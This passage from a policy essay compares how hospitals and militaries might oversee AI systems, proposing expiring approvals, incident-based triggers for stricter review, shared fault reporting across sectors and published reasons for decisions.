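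Government policy has moved against limits set by suppliers. GAO notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that June's NSPM-11 memorandum bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying AI that troops depend on without prior government approval. This protects a unit from losing its software in mid-battle, but it could also delay a supplier that wants to fix a dangerous fault. In medicine, by contrast, makers of faulty devices are expected to recall them.

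A threshold set in a company's terms of use or an agency's own policy is unstable, because new management or a new secretary can change it. Legislation would be better, and the Senate committee's draft defence bill attempted this. In a contract, the two sides could fix any limits before delivery, require long notice before the supplier withdraws, and oblige the supplier to report serious faults and the military to respond within days. When a political leader overrules the experts, a signed record of the reasons would at least establish who took the risk.

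### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold that was right when a panel set it can be wrong a year later if the system has changed. Many products now run on a foundation model, a general model that another company trains and updates, so an update the hospital never requested can change how its renewal software behaves. The FDA's paper therefore raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the device maker's own, according to the law firm Katten. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices evolve (MedTech Dive). The companies would then be reporting changes that could make them lose their approval.

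The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a lobby group, has suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may be less risky and may not need monitoring after sale. Locked models do have one fewer way to go wrong, but they can still start making more errors if the patients get older, the hospital buys a new scanner or an enemy changes tactics.

Approval could expire after a year, or as soon as the supplier replaces the underlying model, unless the panel reviews and renews it. NSPM-11 already requires annual reviews of key guidance, but that guidance stays in force even if a review is late or careless. A busy panel may still renew every approval without reading it. To prevent this, the panel could ask for new evidence before each renewal, such as the past year's audit results and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.

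Frequent small updates need a different arrangement, because no panel can meet every week. The FDA lets device makers agree with it in advance which changes they may make without a new review, and how they will test each one. An army could do the same for a targeting model, and return the system to the stricter level of oversight after any change outside the agreed list.

Incident triggers act faster than expiry dates, but setting one involves a trade-off. For example, an AI might handle 10,000 renewals a month, and a panel might accept one serious error per 10,000. The clinic returns to full review if serious errors in a month reach the trigger.

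| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm in a month, if the error rate is acceptable | Chance of going off within three months, if the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 errors | 8% | 92% |
| 4 errors | 2% | 73% |

The lower trigger would cause about one false alarm a year, which seems acceptable for noticing a tripled error rate sooner. These figures assume that people report every serious error. If they report only half, a trigger of four has an 18% chance of going off within three months. A clinic that relies on triggers therefore has to make reporting easy and avoid punishing people who report errors.

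For strikes, where each error may kill many people, one credible report should be enough. The army could then have people re-verify all targets of that type from new images.

### Common minimum rules or sector discretion

The same general model can now help both doctors and targeting officers, under different rules. The Maven targeting platform uses Claude, and a hospital could also use Claude to summarise patients' notes. In Europe, the AI Act could apply to the medical use but not to the military one.

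Much of this inconsistency is sensible, because no single error limit or approval rule could suit maintenance forecasts, planned strikes and missile defence alike. But giving sector experts full discretion causes a problem, because some facts about a model are true wherever it is used. If a hospital discovers that a model tends to overlook the most recent entry in a long record, an officer who uses the same model to check targets against long intelligence files needs to know. At present that officer would probably hear of it only by chance or from the supplier.

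Common rules about *procedure* would capture most of the benefit while leaving the numbers to each sector. They could be quite short.

| Minimum rule | In a hospital | In a military headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Every approval expires | After a year, or when the underlying model changes | The same, and also when the enemy changes tactics; a named officer may grant a short extension in combat |
| Incidents restore stricter oversight | A set number of serious errors in a month | One credible report of a strike on a protected site |
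| Faults in a shared model reach its other users | Doctors report through the regulator | Officers report through a cleared office that removes secret details |
| Someone publishes the reasons | In full | A summary for the public, and the full text for legislators and inspectors |

A minimum risks becoming all that anyone does. A hospital that now reviews a system every three months might switch to once a year because the rule allows it. Small clinics could also struggle with the paperwork, and the GAO audit suggests that large departments could too. These are good reasons to keep the list short, but not to do without one, because neither Article 14 nor Directive 3000.09 gives an approval an expiry date, and an approval without one can remain in force after the evidence for it is out of date.

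Publishing reasons is probably the easiest of the four rules to follow and the most often resisted. Utah published much of the paperwork for its pilots, so doctors and journalists could question particular drugs and the staged removal of review. The Pentagon declines to say whether any individual weapon has passed its senior review, so outsiders have nothing specific to dispute. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, since an enemy could exploit a published error rate or a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails. But an enemy seems to have less to gain from learning how many weapons officials have reviewed or how many they have refused.

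Written reasons also help the next panel, which has to start again if the record contains only "audit approved". If the record shows that the earlier panel chose audit because a doctor reads one renewal in ten within a week, the next panel can check whether the doctor still does.
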